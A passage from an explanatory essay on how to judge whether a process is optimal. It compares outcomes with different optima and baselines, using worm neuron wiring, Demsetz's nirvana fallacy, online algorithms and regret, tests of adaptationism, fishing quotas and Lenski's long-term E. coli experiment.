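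This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Seo and colleagues set the weights by assuming that the real code is optimal and comparing how far it is from the random average on each objective. A search that uses those weights is more likely to end near the real code. Seo and colleagues also favour plain differences partly because these make the real code a local peak under realistic conditions. Ardell had raised a similar objection to the earlier study, in which the researchers chose the version of the error cost that best separated the real code from random ones. A measure chosen using the real code can't provide independent evidence that the code is optimal.

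### Where a worm keeps its neurons

*C. elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped most of their connections. Building and maintaining connections takes energy, so an efficient layout would place connected neurons close together. Finding the best layout is another quadratic assignment problem, with neurons in place of amino acids and positions in the body in place of blocks of codons.

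In the 1990s Christopher Cherniak argued that the worm's ganglia (clusters of neurons) are in the best possible arrangement. *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections* (Kaiser and Hilgetag, 2006) describes his work as an analysis of 11 ganglia in a row. There are 11!, or 39,916,800, possible orders, few enough for a computer to check. If the actual order needs the least wire, its normalised score is 1 and its optimisation power is about 25 bits.

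Kaiser and Hilgetag rearranged individual neurons instead. They took the positions of 277 neurons and 2,105 connections between them, kept the connections fixed, and swapped neurons to search for a layout with less wire. The search sometimes accepted a worse layout early on to avoid getting stuck at a local peak. The best layout it found needed 48 per cent less wire than the real one. In the real layout, 19 per cent of all swaps of two neurons shortened the wiring, so it was not even a local peak.

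Both results can be true. The ganglia can be in the best order even if moving many neurons to another ganglion, or elsewhere in their own, would shorten the wiring. A layout of 277 neurons also has far more ways to fall short of the best, which would score about 1,850 bits. Kaiser and Hilgetag found the same pattern in the cerebral cortex of macaque monkeys. They confirmed that a group of 11 areas was in the best arrangement, as an earlier study had found, but rearranging could save 10 per cent of the wiring among 18 areas and 32 per cent among 95. Part of the difference may come from how distance was measured, because the earlier studies counted how many neighbours apart two components were, while Kaiser and Hilgetag used actual distances.

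The macaque data also show how misleading rarity can be. When Kaiser and Hilgetag shuffled the 95 areas at random, every layout in their sample needed at least 14 per cent more wire than the real one. But when they swapped just two areas at a time, 29 per cent of the swaps saved wire. The random shuffles missed these improvements because they moved nearly every area at once. A study that used only the shuffles could have reported that the real layout was better than all the alternatives.

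### Short paths and fixed neurons

Kaiser and Hilgetag suggest that nervous systems use extra wire because long connections let signals cross the network in fewer steps, which makes processing faster and more reliable. To test this, they left the neurons in place and replaced the connections with an equal number of the shortest possible ones. This cut the wiring by up to 90 per cent, but signals had to pass through more neurons.

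This may explain why the worm has long connections, but not why its neurons are where they are. The layout that saves 48 per cent of the wire keeps every connection, so a signal takes as many steps as before. Any benefit of the present layout must come from something else, such as having some neurons close to the muscles they control.

The evidence that the networks are optimised for short paths also lacks a suitable baseline. On a scale from the fewest possible steps (0) to the most (1), Kaiser and Hilgetag found that the real networks scored close to 0. But networks with randomly chosen connections also scored close to 0 (0.02 for the worm and 0.01 for the macaque). Almost any network with that many connections has short paths, unless its connections are all local. The real networks are therefore close to the optimum on this objective, but being that close is not rare.

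Gushchin and Tang (2015), in *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network*, accounted for the worm's muscles and sense organs by keeping the neurons that serve them in place. They moved only the 86 interneurons, which mainly connect other neurons, and let these take any position in the body.

| What moved | Where it could go | Wire saved |
|---|---|---|
| 11 ganglia | The 11 existing places | None |
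| 277 neurons | The 277 existing positions | 48% |
| 86 interneurons | Anywhere in the worm's body | 35% |

The drop from 48 to 35 per cent does not measure how much of the extra wire the muscles and sense organs explain. Holding most of the neurons in place leaves less to improve, but letting the others move anywhere allows savings that swapping neurons' positions does not.

Gushchin and Tang also calculated the wiring for random positions of the interneurons, so their results can be turned into normalised scores. The wiring averages 955 mm with the interneurons in random positions, and is 663 mm in the real worm and 430 mm in the best layout, which gives the real worm a score of 0.56. But nobody knows exactly how the burden of a connection depends on its length. If it grows with the square of the length, so that a connection twice as long is four times the burden, the best layout reduces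 the real worm's total by 64 per cent instead of 35, and the worm's score falls to 0.26.

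## Which optimum a process should be compared with

Gushchin and Tang's best layout would use a third less wire than the worm's real one, but only if a worm could grow with its neurons in those places. Economists have a similar dispute about how to judge markets and laws. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) criticised the "nirvana approach" of comparing a real institution with an "ideal norm" and calling it inefficient if it falls short. He recommended comparing it with other arrangements that people could actually set up.

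### The nirvana approach

Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) explains that Demsetz was responding to a 1962 paper on invention by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow argued that free markets invest too little in research, partly because research is risky and firms can't fully insure against failure. A discovery also does the most good if everyone can use it for free, but then nobody earns anything by making it.

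Demsetz thought such arguments were prone to three fallacies. In "the grass is always greener", someone shows that the market falls short and concludes that the government should step in, without checking how well governments fund research. In "the free lunch", they count missing insurance as waste, although the insurance might cost more to write and police than it is worth. In "the people could be different", they blame the market because insured researchers would work less hard, although any other arrangement would rely on the same people. In another paper from that year, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2020), Demsetz wrote that removing every imperfection is efficient only if it costs nothing.

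Suppose an ideal way of funding research would produce benefits worth 100. The present way produces 70, and the best reform anyone has proposed would produce 60. The present way is 30 short of the ideal but is still the best available. In a passage that Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes, Demsetz accepts an ideal as a standard if we measure every practical alternative against it.

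We can choose between these two arrangements without knowing the value of the ideal, because 70 is more than 60. But the ideal does limit how much we could gain from an arrangement that nobody has thought of yet. Looking for one may be worthwhile if the shortfall is 30, but probably isn't if it is 1. If we can also break the shortfall down by cause, we learn where the gains might be.

Moving part of the way towards an ideal does not always improve the outcome. For example, if the fastest route uses a bridge that is closed, a driver who follows that route will reach the river and be unable to cross. Economists call this the problem of the second best.

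It is also harder to compare real alternatives than to recommend doing so. Cole (2013) finds it ironic that Demsetz's own 1967 paper on property rights claimed to compare institutions but analysed only one, and considers the paper a perfect example of the nirvana approach.

### Four optima for one trip

Suppose the courier now always drives the same road but can choose when to leave. Every week he tries leaving half an hour earlier or later, and he keeps the new time if the trips take less time. He has settled on 7:30. One Tuesday, an unannounced strike at a factory keeps the usual lorries off the road around 9:30.

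| Departure | 7:00 | 7:30 | 8:00 | 8:30 | 9:00 | 9:30 | 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual minutes, published by the town | 56 | 48 | 55 | 65 | 56 | 50 | 40 |
| Minutes on this Tuesday | 56 | 48 | 55 | 65 | 56 | 30 | 40 |

The courier takes 48 minutes. We could compare this with at least four different optima.

The ideal optimum, with none of his limits, is a 20-minute trip on a straight, empty road. The hindsight optimum keeps the van, the road and the seven departure times, but assumes he knew everything about the day, so he leaves at 9:30 and takes 30 minutes. The feasible optimum also limits him to the information he could have had that morning. Going by the published times, he would leave at 10:00, which takes 40 minutes. The last optimum is the best result he can reach by moving his departure half an hour at a time, if every move has to be an improvement. That is the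 48 minutes he already takes, because leaving at 7:00 or 8:00 is slower.

If the baseline is 50 minutes, the average for the seven departures on that Tuesday, the same trip gets four very different scores.

| Optimum | Best time | Optimality gap | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 20 minutes | 28 minutes | 0.07 |
| Hindsight | 30 minutes | 18 minutes | 0.10 |
| Feasible | 40 minutes | 8 minutes | 0.20 |
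| Reachable by small steps | 48 minutes | 0 minutes | 1 |

The differences between the optima are more useful than any single score. Reading the published times before choosing would save 8 minutes. Knowing about the strike would save another 10, and a better road could save 10 more. The first 8 minutes are relevant to an employer deciding whether to blame the courier, and the last 10 are relevant to a town deciding whether to build a road.

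The feasible optimum is the choice with the best expected result, which won't always have the best actual result. If an accident had blocked the road at 10:00, leaving then would still have been the better decision on the information available, but the courier could have done better than the feasible optimum by luck.

We can learn little about the courier's method from his perfect score in the last row, because any search that stops only when no small change helps will get the same score. His final departure time depends on the time he tried first, just as the local peak a genetic code reaches depends on the code it started from. If he had first tried 9:00, the same method would have led him to 10:00.

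### What someone who knew the future would have paid

Computer scientists can measure exactly how much a lack of information worsens a result. An online algorithm must make decisions before receiving all of its input. Weinberg (2022), in *Online Algorithms*, compares the algorithm's cost with that of the best solution available to someone who knows the entire input in advance. The algorithm has a competitive ratio of C if its cost is at most C times the cost of that solution on every input.

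The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and who doesn't know how many days she will ski. A clairvoyant skier would rent if the season would last fewer than 10 days and otherwise buy at once, so she would never pay more than 10. Without randomness, an ordinary skier can only choose the day on which she will buy skis if she is still skiing. Her worst case is that the season ends that day, because she then uses the skis she bought only once.

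| Day of purchase | Cost if the season ends that day | Clairvoyant's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 14 + 10 = 24 | 10 | 2.4 |

Up to day 10, waiting longer also increases the clairvoyant's cost in the worst case, so the ratio falls. After that, the clairvoyant's cost stays at 10 while the skier pays more rent the longer she waits, so the ratio rises. Buying on day 10 is therefore the best rule, and guarantees she pays at most 1.9 times what she would have paid with perfect foresight. In general, if the price is a whole number of days' rent, the best ratio is 2 − (rent ÷ price).

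She can do better by deciding partly at random. Ziegler, in *Design & Analysis of Algorithms*, gives a rule based on a coin toss. On heads, the skier buys once she has paid as much in rent as the skis cost, and on tails, once she has paid two thirds of that amount. In a long season she pays 2 or 1⅔ times the price, an average of 11/6, or about 1.83. If she always followed the heads rule, the ratio would be 2. The 11/6 guarantee applies to her average cost, and only if the length of the season doesn't depend on the coin.

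The competitive ratio can expose weaknesses in a method that looks sensible. Suppose a program keeps 100 items in a list and searches from the front whenever a user asks for one, so finding the item in tenth place takes 10 steps. After each search, the program can move the item forward without using extra steps, and it does so to keep the items sorted by how often users have asked for them. If users ask for one item 100 times in a row, then the next item 100 times, and so on through the list repeatedly, each item starts at the back and climbs only about one place per request. Weinberg's formula gives 5,149 steps for each run of 100 requests. Someone who knew the requests in advance would move each item to the front after its first request in the run and need only 199 steps.

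A simpler rule, which always moves the last item found to the front, also needs 199 steps here. Weinberg proves that it never takes more than twice as many steps in total as the clairvoyant. The rule is wasteful if nobody asks for the item again for a long time, but in that case even a clairvoyant can't save much.

The guarantee holds for any input, but it doesn't account for how likely each input is. The University of Bonn's *Algorithms and Uncertainty* (2020) describes competitive analysis as very robust but very pessimistic, because it assumes no prior knowledge. A skier who has gone 50 times every winter should buy skis on the first day. If she followed the rule with the best competitive ratio, she would rent for nine days before buying and pay 19 instead of 10.

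### Regret against the best fixed choice

Comparison with a clairvoyant can be too demanding to be informative. If travel times on two roads change unpredictably every day, a clairvoyant driver always takes the faster one, and no ordinary driver can get near that result. Regret uses an easier comparison. It is the total loss over all rounds minus the total loss from making the best single choice in every round. For the driver, that choice is the road with the lower total travel time over all the days, although nobody could have known in advance which road that was.

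A method called multiplicative weights keeps regret low. The courier starts by giving each of eight routes the same weight. Every evening he finds out how long each route would have taken, and he reduces the weights of the slow ones by more than those of the fast ones. The next day he picks a route at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. If the loss in each round is between 0 and 1, there are N options and he knows the number of rounds T in advance, he can set the size of the reductions so that

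expected regret ≤ √(T × ln N / 2)

If every trip takes between 30 and 90 minutes, one unit of loss is 60 minutes. After 100 trips, his expected regret is at most about 10.2 units, or 6.1 minutes per trip. After 10,000 trips, it is at most about 102 units, or 0.6 minutes per trip. Because the bound grows as the square root of the number of trips, the average regret per trip shrinks towards zero. If he only learns the time of the route he drove, the best methods have a larger bound, but it still grows as the square root of the number of trips.

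No method can avoid this growth in every case. Suppose a fair coin decides each morning which of two roads is clear. However a driver chooses, she can expect to be right only half the time, or on 50 days out of 100. But the road that turns out to have been clear more often will have been clear on about 54 of those days, on average. Over 10,000 days, the figures are 5,000 and about 5,040. Her regret grows from about 4 to about 40 because she is compared with a road picked after the results are known.

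A process can have low regret and still perform badly if every fixed choice is bad. Suppose one road takes 30 minutes on odd dates and 90 on even dates, and the other does the reverse. Each road averages 60 minutes, so a driver who averages 60 has no regret, even though she could have averaged 30 by choosing her road according to the date. To detect that shortfall, we would have to compare her with the best rule that uses the date, which is a harder standard.

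Regret also assumes that earlier choices don't affect later conditions. If a baker's prices today influence who comes tomorrow, it makes little sense to calculate what the customers who came would have paid at a different price, because a lower price might have brought different customers.

### Limits on an optimum that nobody can compute

The comparisons so far require knowing the optimum, at least afterwards. Finding it is often impractical, even with complete information. A courier who has to visit 20 places and return to the start has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours, and the number grows very fast as places are added. Mathematicians can still show that a tour is close to the shortest without finding the shortest.

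Relaxing the problem of finding the shortest tour means dropping some of its constraints. Every tour that was allowed before is still allowed, so the best solution to the relaxed problem can't be longer than the shortest tour. If the relaxed problem is easy enough to solve exactly, the length of its best solution is a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour. Suppose a courier's tour has length 103 and a relaxation gives a bound of 100. The shortest tour is at least 100 long, so the courier's tour is at most 3 per cent longer than the shortest.

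The bound's usefulness depends on which constraint we drop. Suppose four stops are at the corners of a rectangle measuring 3 km by 4 km, and the courier drives around the edge, a tour of 14 km. Removing any one leg from a tour leaves roads that still connect every stop, so the shortest network connecting all four is no longer than the shortest tour. That network uses two short sides and one long side, which gives a bound of 10 km. This only proves that the courier's tour is at most 40 per cent longer than the shortest possible tour.

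Another relaxation uses the fact that a tour takes two roads at each stop, one in and one out. We choose the two shortest roads at each stop, without requiring the chosen roads to form a single loop. At each corner these are 3 km and 4 km long, so the total over the four corners is 28 km. Adding up the roads at every stop counts each road in a tour twice, so we halve the total to get a lower bound of 14 km. This equals the length of the courier's tour, which proves that no tour is shorter. On other maps the chosen roads can form several separate loops, and the bound is then usually below the length of the shortest tour.

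A gap between a result and a bound can therefore arise because the result is suboptimal or because the bound is loose. The tour of length 103 might already be the shortest, even though the bound is 100. If random tours average 150, using the bound in the normalised score gives (150 − 103)/(150 − 100), or 0.94, so the true score is between 0.94 and 1. A computer search can err in the other direction by missing the best solution, as in the work on the genetic code, so using a search and a relaxation together gives both an upper and a lower limit on the optimum.

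The physical limits in the work of Bauer, Bialek and colleagues are also bounds of this kind, because they drop every constraint except the laws of physics. An organism that performs close to such a limit must be close to the feasible optimum. One that performs far below it may be badly adapted, or it may face constraints that the calculation left out. Demsetz objects, in effect, that economists who take the nirvana approach assume the first explanation without ruling out the second.

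### Adding constraints until anything is optimal

The opposite mistake is to add constraints until the actual outcome is the best one left, which can be done for any trip. For example, the courier's 48 minutes become optimal if we assume that he dislikes leaving late, has never heard of the published times and can't change his habits by more than half an hour.

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, accused many evolutionary biologists of this kind of reasoning. They wrote that these biologists divide an organism into separate traits and propose an adaptive story for each one. If a trait is not optimal for its supposed purpose, the biologists explain the shortfall as a trade-off with another. Poor performance then also counts as a product of adaptation, so no observation could count against the claim that the trait is adaptive.

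The spandrels in the title are the tapering triangular spaces that inevitably form between rounded arches when they support a dome. In St Mark's in Venice they hold mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the building around them. Gould and Lewontin argued that many traits may, like spandrels, be by-products, arising from how organisms grow, and that others may have spread by chance.

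John Maynard Smith, a biologist who did much to develop optimality models, had given a different account of them in 1978, in which biologists use them to test specific assumptions and not the general claim that nature optimises. To build such a model, a biologist has to specify which traits are possible, what selection maximises and how offspring inherit the trait. If the model's prediction fails, at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

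Much good research involves revising a model after its prediction fails, which can lead a biologist to discover a drawback or a limit that nobody had noticed. But if the model is always what gets revised, no failed prediction ever counts against optimality itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* describes this as a consequence of one form of adaptationism, the view that selection is the only important cause of most traits. Supporters of this view respond to a mismatch by replacing the model, whereas opponents see the mismatch as possible evidence against selection.

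### A test that optimality could fail

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, wanted to make optimality a possible conclusion of research instead of an assumption. They distinguish three claims about a trait, each stronger than the one before:

- Natural selection played some role in its evolution.
- Natural selection was an important cause of its evolution.
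- Natural selection is enough to explain the trait, and the trait is locally optimal, meaning better than the alternatives available in that population.

Sickle-cell anaemia shows how the second claim can be true and the third false. In places with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene are better protected than those with none, while two copies cause serious disease. Selection keeps the gene common. But when both parents have one copy, on average only half of their children do, so selection can't produce a population in which everyone has the best combination.

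Orzack and Sober's test has two parts. First, the model's predicted numbers have to match the observed ones by an ordinary statistical standard, so getting the direction right is not enough. To show how subjective looser judgements can be, they use one set of data on wasp sex ratios. Randy Thornhill and John Alcock wrote that it matched the predictions with "incredible precision", while Egbert Leigh saw "a great deal of scatter".

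Second, individuals must not differ significantly in how well they fit the prediction, because an average can match an optimum that no individual has reached. If the best strategy is to do one thing 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, a population in which 60 per cent of individuals always do the first and the rest always do the second has the right average, but nobody follows the best strategy.

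Orzack and Sober looked through hundreds of studies and found only two sets that allowed both parts of the test. One concerned a digger wasp, *Sphex ichneumoneus*. A female either digs her own nest or enters one that another female has dug. Entering saves work but can lead to conflict with the owner, and it becomes less beneficial as more wasps do it. The model therefore predicts a mix of the two strategies in which no wasp would do better by switching. In New Hampshire, the observed mix matched the prediction and the wasps did not differ significantly from one another, so Orzack and Sober accept that the nesting behaviour there is optimal. The same model did not fit the behaviour of the wasps in Michigan.

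The New Hampshire result is weaker than it sounds, because a wasp makes only about 12 such decisions in her life. A wasp that enters nests a quarter of the time would do so 3 times on average, and one that enters half the time would do so 6 times, but both counts vary considerably by chance, so a study needs many wasps to detect such differences. Orzack and Sober warn that a trait is more likely to look optimal when a study includes too few individuals.

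The stable mix is optimal only in the sense that it is the best reply to what the others do. Like the selfish behaviour that selection can spread, it need not be best for the population. Metz (2008) shows that natural selection maximises a fixed quantity, such as a population's growth rate, only when organisms and their environment affect each other in particularly simple ways. In other cases, there may be no single quantity that evolution increases.

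The second set of studies measured the sex ratios of *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs in the pupae of flies. Brothers compete to mate, so a mother who lays alone needs few sons. In the simplest model, the best share of sons for n mothers laying together is (n − 1)/2n, which is 0 for one mother, 25 per cent for two and close to 50 per cent for many. Researchers compared 12 strains, each descended from one female. Most strains changed their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but none closely matched the predicted ratios, and the strains differed from one another. Orzack and Sober conclude that selection was important but the behaviour is not optimal according to these models.

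They suggested that 40 or 50 studies of this kind might settle whether most traits are optimal. In their view, adaptationism would be correct if 45 of 50 traits passed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists only the papers they had already identified.

Several critics think the test needs more than that. Brandon and Rausher (2017), in *Testing Adaptationism*, call both the hypothesis and the method seriously flawed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of their objections is that whether a trait is locally optimal is a separate question from how important selection was, so optimality models are unsuited to measuring the importance of selection. Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, argues that biologists seldom use the models to claim that selection was the only important influence, and more often claim only that the model correctly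 represents what selection contributed. That claim could be true of *Nasonia*, but it wouldn't justify calling the wasps' sex ratios optimal.

### Which constraints can be checked

A good fit could also come from wrong assumptions that happen to cancel out. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptationism and Optimality* describes work by Herre, Machado and West on fig wasps, whose sex ratios usually changed in the direction the model predicted but seldom by the right amount. The researchers argue that interpreting such a result requires testing the model's assumptions too.

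Orzack and Sober accept that a biologist may revise the constraints after a failed prediction, but they want a reason for the change that is independent of the failure. For example, the simplest sex-ratio model predicts that a mother laying alone should have no sons, but in many species such mothers nearly always have some. A mother with no sons would leave her daughters without mates if no other males were nearby. We can watch how the daughters mate to check whether they depend on their brothers for mates, without using the sex ratio we are trying to explain.

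The same standard separates other constraints that we can check from those that merely protect a claim.

| Proposed constraint | Independent check |
|---|---|
| The courier could not have known that 10:00 is faster | Find out whether he had access to the published times |
| A wasp can't tell how many others are laying nearby | Change the number and see whether her sex ratio changes |
| Not everyone in a population can have one copy of the sickle-cell gene | Follow how families inherit the gene |
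| The genetic code can't swap the amino acids of two blocks | Look at how the codes of living organisms have changed |
| The trait must have some unknown benefit | None until someone proposes a benefit |

These checks vary in strength. A wasp might notice the other wasps and not respond, so an unchanged sex ratio doesn't prove that she lacks the information. The absence of block swaps in living organisms may mean only that they are rare. The sickle-cell check is much stronger, because the gene's inheritance follows rules that biologists have confirmed for many other genes and species.

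Biologists don't need to defend a constraint in this way if it applies to all the alternatives they want to compare. Orzack and Sober point out that elephants can't escape predators by flying, but this doesn't count against the claim that an elephant's leg is the best one available to elephants. A constraint that affects only some of the alternatives does need defending, because including or omitting it can decide which alternative comes out best.

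Additional constraints also make it easier for a model to fit data by accident. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raised this problem about Orzack and Sober's test, which compares a selection-only model with one that adds other influences. The more complex model will usually fit the existing data better even if the added influences are not real. One remedy is to fix the constraints using one population and then predict another. When this was done with digger wasps, the model that worked in New Hampshire failed in Michigan. Anyone who explains small families as the optimal response to a hidden disadvantage of large ones should also be able to measure that disadvantage and predict where families will be larger because it is smaller.

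## What would have happened without the process

We can't tell how much a process contributed to an outcome from the optimum alone. Suppose a lake held 60 tonnes of fish when the local authority introduced a fishing quota, and holds 80 tonnes five years later. If the best policy would have produced 90 tonnes, the lake is 10 tonnes short of the optimum, whether the quota caused all of the increase or none of it. To measure the quota's effect, we need to know how much fish the lake would hold now without it.

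Statisticians describe this problem in terms of potential outcomes. The lake has one potential outcome with the quota and another without it, and the effect of the quota is the difference between them. Biologists can estimate the first by surveying the lake, but nobody can observe the second because the quota was in place. The optimum is also hypothetical, but we can sometimes calculate or bound it from the rules of the problem, as with the courier's shortest tour. The outcome without the quota depends on what the weather, the fish and the people fishing would have done, and no set of rules determines that.

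### One lake and four baselines

"Without the quota" can mean at least four things: the authority took no action, the earlier trend continued, the authority picked a policy at random, or it adopted a typical substitute, such as the shorter fishing season that neighbouring authorities use.

| Without the quota | Baseline | Gain from the quota | Largest possible gain | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
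| No action, and the stock stays at its starting level | 60 | 20 | 30 | 67% |
| The earlier trend continues | 75 | 5 | 15 | 33% |
| A policy picked at random | 50 | 30 | 40 | 75% |
| A shorter season, as in neighbouring areas | 82 | −2 | 8 | −25% |

The last column is the normalised score. The actual stock and the optimum are the same in every row, so the results differ only because the baselines do. A different optimum would change the scores but not the gains.

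Each baseline suits a different purpose. Someone judging whether the authority chose its policy with any skill could compare that policy with a random one. Someone deciding whether to keep the quota or switch to a shorter season needs the last row, the only one where the quota looks like a mistake.

The starting level is the easiest baseline to obtain, but it is accurate only if the stock would have stayed the same without the quota. Authorities tend to introduce quotas after bad years, and an unusually low stock often recovers partly by itself, so this baseline can be too low. Extending the earlier trend allows for a recovery that has already begun, but it can set the baseline too high, because growth slows when the fish run short of food.

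### A reference agent as a measuring stick

Optimisation power depends on the same choice, through the default distribution. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that a measure with no explicit default still has an implicit one, which is only made to look objective. Their example was a measure that counts all describable outcomes equally. We could list one outcome in which the laws of physics continue to hold and a vast number in which they break in various ways. Anything that ranked the first outcome highest would then seem to be an extraordinarily powerful optimiser.

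In another example from that discussion, the owner of an untidy room thinks it has only a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy unless she puts a tidying robot in it, so the robot scores 11 bits when it succeeds. But if she would otherwise have asked a neighbour who tidies the room half the time, the robot scores only 1 bit for the same work. The formula is easy to apply, and nearly all the difficulty is in deciding whether the alternative to the robot is an empty room or the neighbour, and then in estimating the probability that the room would become tidy.

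*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests fixing a reference agent as a "measuring stick". We put this agent in the same environment, with the same range of starting conditions, and work out how probable each state is at each later time. Those probabilities become the default distribution. The reference agent can be another optimiser or one that takes no action.

This makes the baseline explicit, but we still have to choose the agent. Even "no action" can be ambiguous. For example, an authority that does nothing keeps a quota that renews automatically, but loses one that it has to renew every year.

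We also have to choose when to compare the results. Suppose the objective is the annual catch, and the authority closes the lake to fishing for two years to let the stock recover. After two years the closure looks much worse than doing nothing, but after ten it may look much better. Requiring the outcome to improve at every step isn't a good way to avoid this choice, because it would rule out any policy that accepts a temporary loss for a larger gain later.

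Biologists usually measure the fitness of microbes by growing two types together and seeing which increases faster, so they have to choose which type to compare against. Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, describes yeast experiments by Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams in which a second type outcompeted the first and a third outcompeted the second, but the first could outcompete the third. Whether the third type was an improvement therefore depends on whether it is compared with the second or the first.

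The process under study can also affect the reference. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) compare two common measures of a mutant's advantage over the wild type (the ordinary strain). One is the difference in their growth over a whole cycle, from fresh food until the next transfer. The other divides the mutant's growth by the wild type's, giving an advantage per generation. Suppose researchers grow two mutants in separate flasks, each with the same wild type, and the food lasts longer in the second flask.

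| | Doublings of the mutant | Doublings of the wild type | Advantage per cycle | Advantage per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant A | 6 | 4 | 2 doublings | 50% |
| Mutant B | 11 | 8 | 3 doublings | 38% |

Mutant B is fitter per cycle and mutant A is fitter per generation. The rankings can differ because the wild type's growth depends on which mutant shares its flask, so each mutant is compared with a different baseline. Fink and Manhart simulated competitions based on measured growth curves of yeast mutants. The two measures agreed closely overall, but some mutants had very different ranks under each.

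### When several processes affect the same outcome

When several processes act on the same outcome, comparing it with what would happen without any of them can hide their effects. Suppose a hatchery adds fish to a lake while poachers take them out. The lake would hold 60 tonnes of fish with neither, 80 with only the hatchery and 40 with only the poachers. With both, it holds 60. The hatchery adds 20 tonnes and the poachers remove 20, so both are succeeding by their own standards. But someone who compared the lake with one that had neither would find no difference, and might conclude that nothing was optimising anything.

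Now suppose the lake can feed only 80 tonnes of fish, and either a hatchery or a fishing ban would be enough to raise the stock from 60 to 80. The authority introduces both. Removing only one of them would leave the stock at 80, because the other is enough. Each therefore has an effect of zero, although together they have an effect of 20 tonnes, a situation philosophers call overdetermination.

Measuring each policy alone against a lake with neither doesn't solve the problem, since it credits each with 20 tonnes, for a total of 40. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages the amount each policy adds over every order in which the authority could have introduced them. Whichever comes first adds 20 and the other adds nothing, so each gets credit for 10. These credits add up to the correct total of 20, but introducing or abolishing either policy would not change the outcome by 10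 tonnes.

In a third case, a quota keeps the stock at 80 tonnes, and an angling club would restock the lake if the stock fell below 70. Without the quota, the stock would have fallen below 70 and the club would have restocked the lake, which would now hold 78 tonnes. The effect of the quota is therefore only 2 tonnes, even though the quota alone kept the stock at 80.

The 2-tonne figure is right for an authority deciding whether to keep paying inspectors, at least if restocking costs the authority nothing. It is misleading for a historian explaining why the lake is full of fish, who would do better to trace what the quota and the club each did. The club has no effect as long as the quota works, so to measure what it could contribute, we would have to see what happens when the quota fails.

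### Replication and the frozen ancestor

A participant in the discussion of the tidying robot pointed out that we can observe what happens to the room without the robot, rather than imagine it. We can set up the messy room and record what happens with the robot, then set up the room the same way and record what happens without it.

Richard Lenski has come close to doing this with evolution. In 1988 he started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one strain, identical except for a harmless genetic marker, and kept each in its own flask. Every day since, someone has moved 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask with a limited supply of glucose. According to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025), the experiment has reached 82,000 generations.

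Lenski's group freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations and can revive it later, which Fox and Lenski (2015) describe in *From Here to Eternity* as a form of time travel. Researchers can grow the thawed ancestor in the same flask as its descendants, so they can compare the descendants with the ancestor itself rather than a reconstruction. Over 50,000 generations, a typical population became about 70 per cent fitter than the ancestor, while a typical pair of populations differed by only a few per cent. If the gain had depended mainly on lucky accidents, the 12 populations should have differed much more in fitness.

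The ancestor shows what the bacteria would be like if they had not changed, rather than if they had kept reproducing without natural selection. In that case, they would probably have accumulated harmful mutations and become less fit than the ancestor, so the figure of 70 per cent may understate what selection achieved. Selection acted in all 12 flasks, so comparing them with one another can't correct for this.

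The comparison between flasks instead shows how repeatable the results are. After about 31,000 generations, one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in every flask from the start. If we use the 12 populations as a default distribution, this outcome scores log₂ 12, or 3.6 bits. But with one success in 12, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to nearly 40 per cent, so the score could be anywhere from about 9 bits down to 1.4 bits.

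Zachary Blount revived samples from different points in that population's history and used them to start thousands of new populations. He wanted to know whether the right mutation could have produced the ability at any time, or only after certain earlier mutations. Lenski reports that efficient growth on citrate does require certain other mutations, so a rate estimated from the ancestor wouldn't apply to its later descendants.

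Fox asked Lenski why the experiment had only one set of conditions, when most experiments compare at least two. Lenski answered that he wanted to measure how much the populations would vary, which takes many replicates, and that splitting 12 flasks into two groups of six would have made this harder. His group later used the evolved bacteria in an experiment that separated three influences on the result. They took one strain from each of the 12 populations, started three new populations from it, and switched all 36 to a different food. The average rise in fitness measured adaptation. Differences between populations with different ancestors measured the effect of history, and differences between populations with the same ancestor measured chance.

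This is some of the best evidence available for any baseline in evolution, but it doesn't show how fit the bacteria could become. Their improvement is slowing, yet the curve that best fits it has no upper limit. So we can say that they are 70 per cent fitter than their ancestor, but we can't give them a normalised score.

Replication also requires a process that researchers can restart. As *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* points out, biologists can't replicate the evolutionary history of natural populations. Economic historians can't replicate the history of a country either.

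### Choosing at random who gets the process

Two lakes are never as alike as two flasks from the same culture, but an authority that can choose which lakes get a quota can still obtain a baseline by choosing at random. To see why, suppose we could see both potential outcomes for four lakes.

| Lake | Tonnes with a quota | Tonnes without a quota | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 75 | +5 |
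| East | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| South | 90 | 95 | −5 |
| West | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| Average | 70 | 60 | +10 |

In reality we would see only one of the two figures for each lake. If the authority gives quotas to the lakes most in need, East and West, those two will average 55 tonnes, while North and South, without quotas, will average 85. The quotas will appear to reduce the average by 30 tonnes, even though they helped both lakes that got them.

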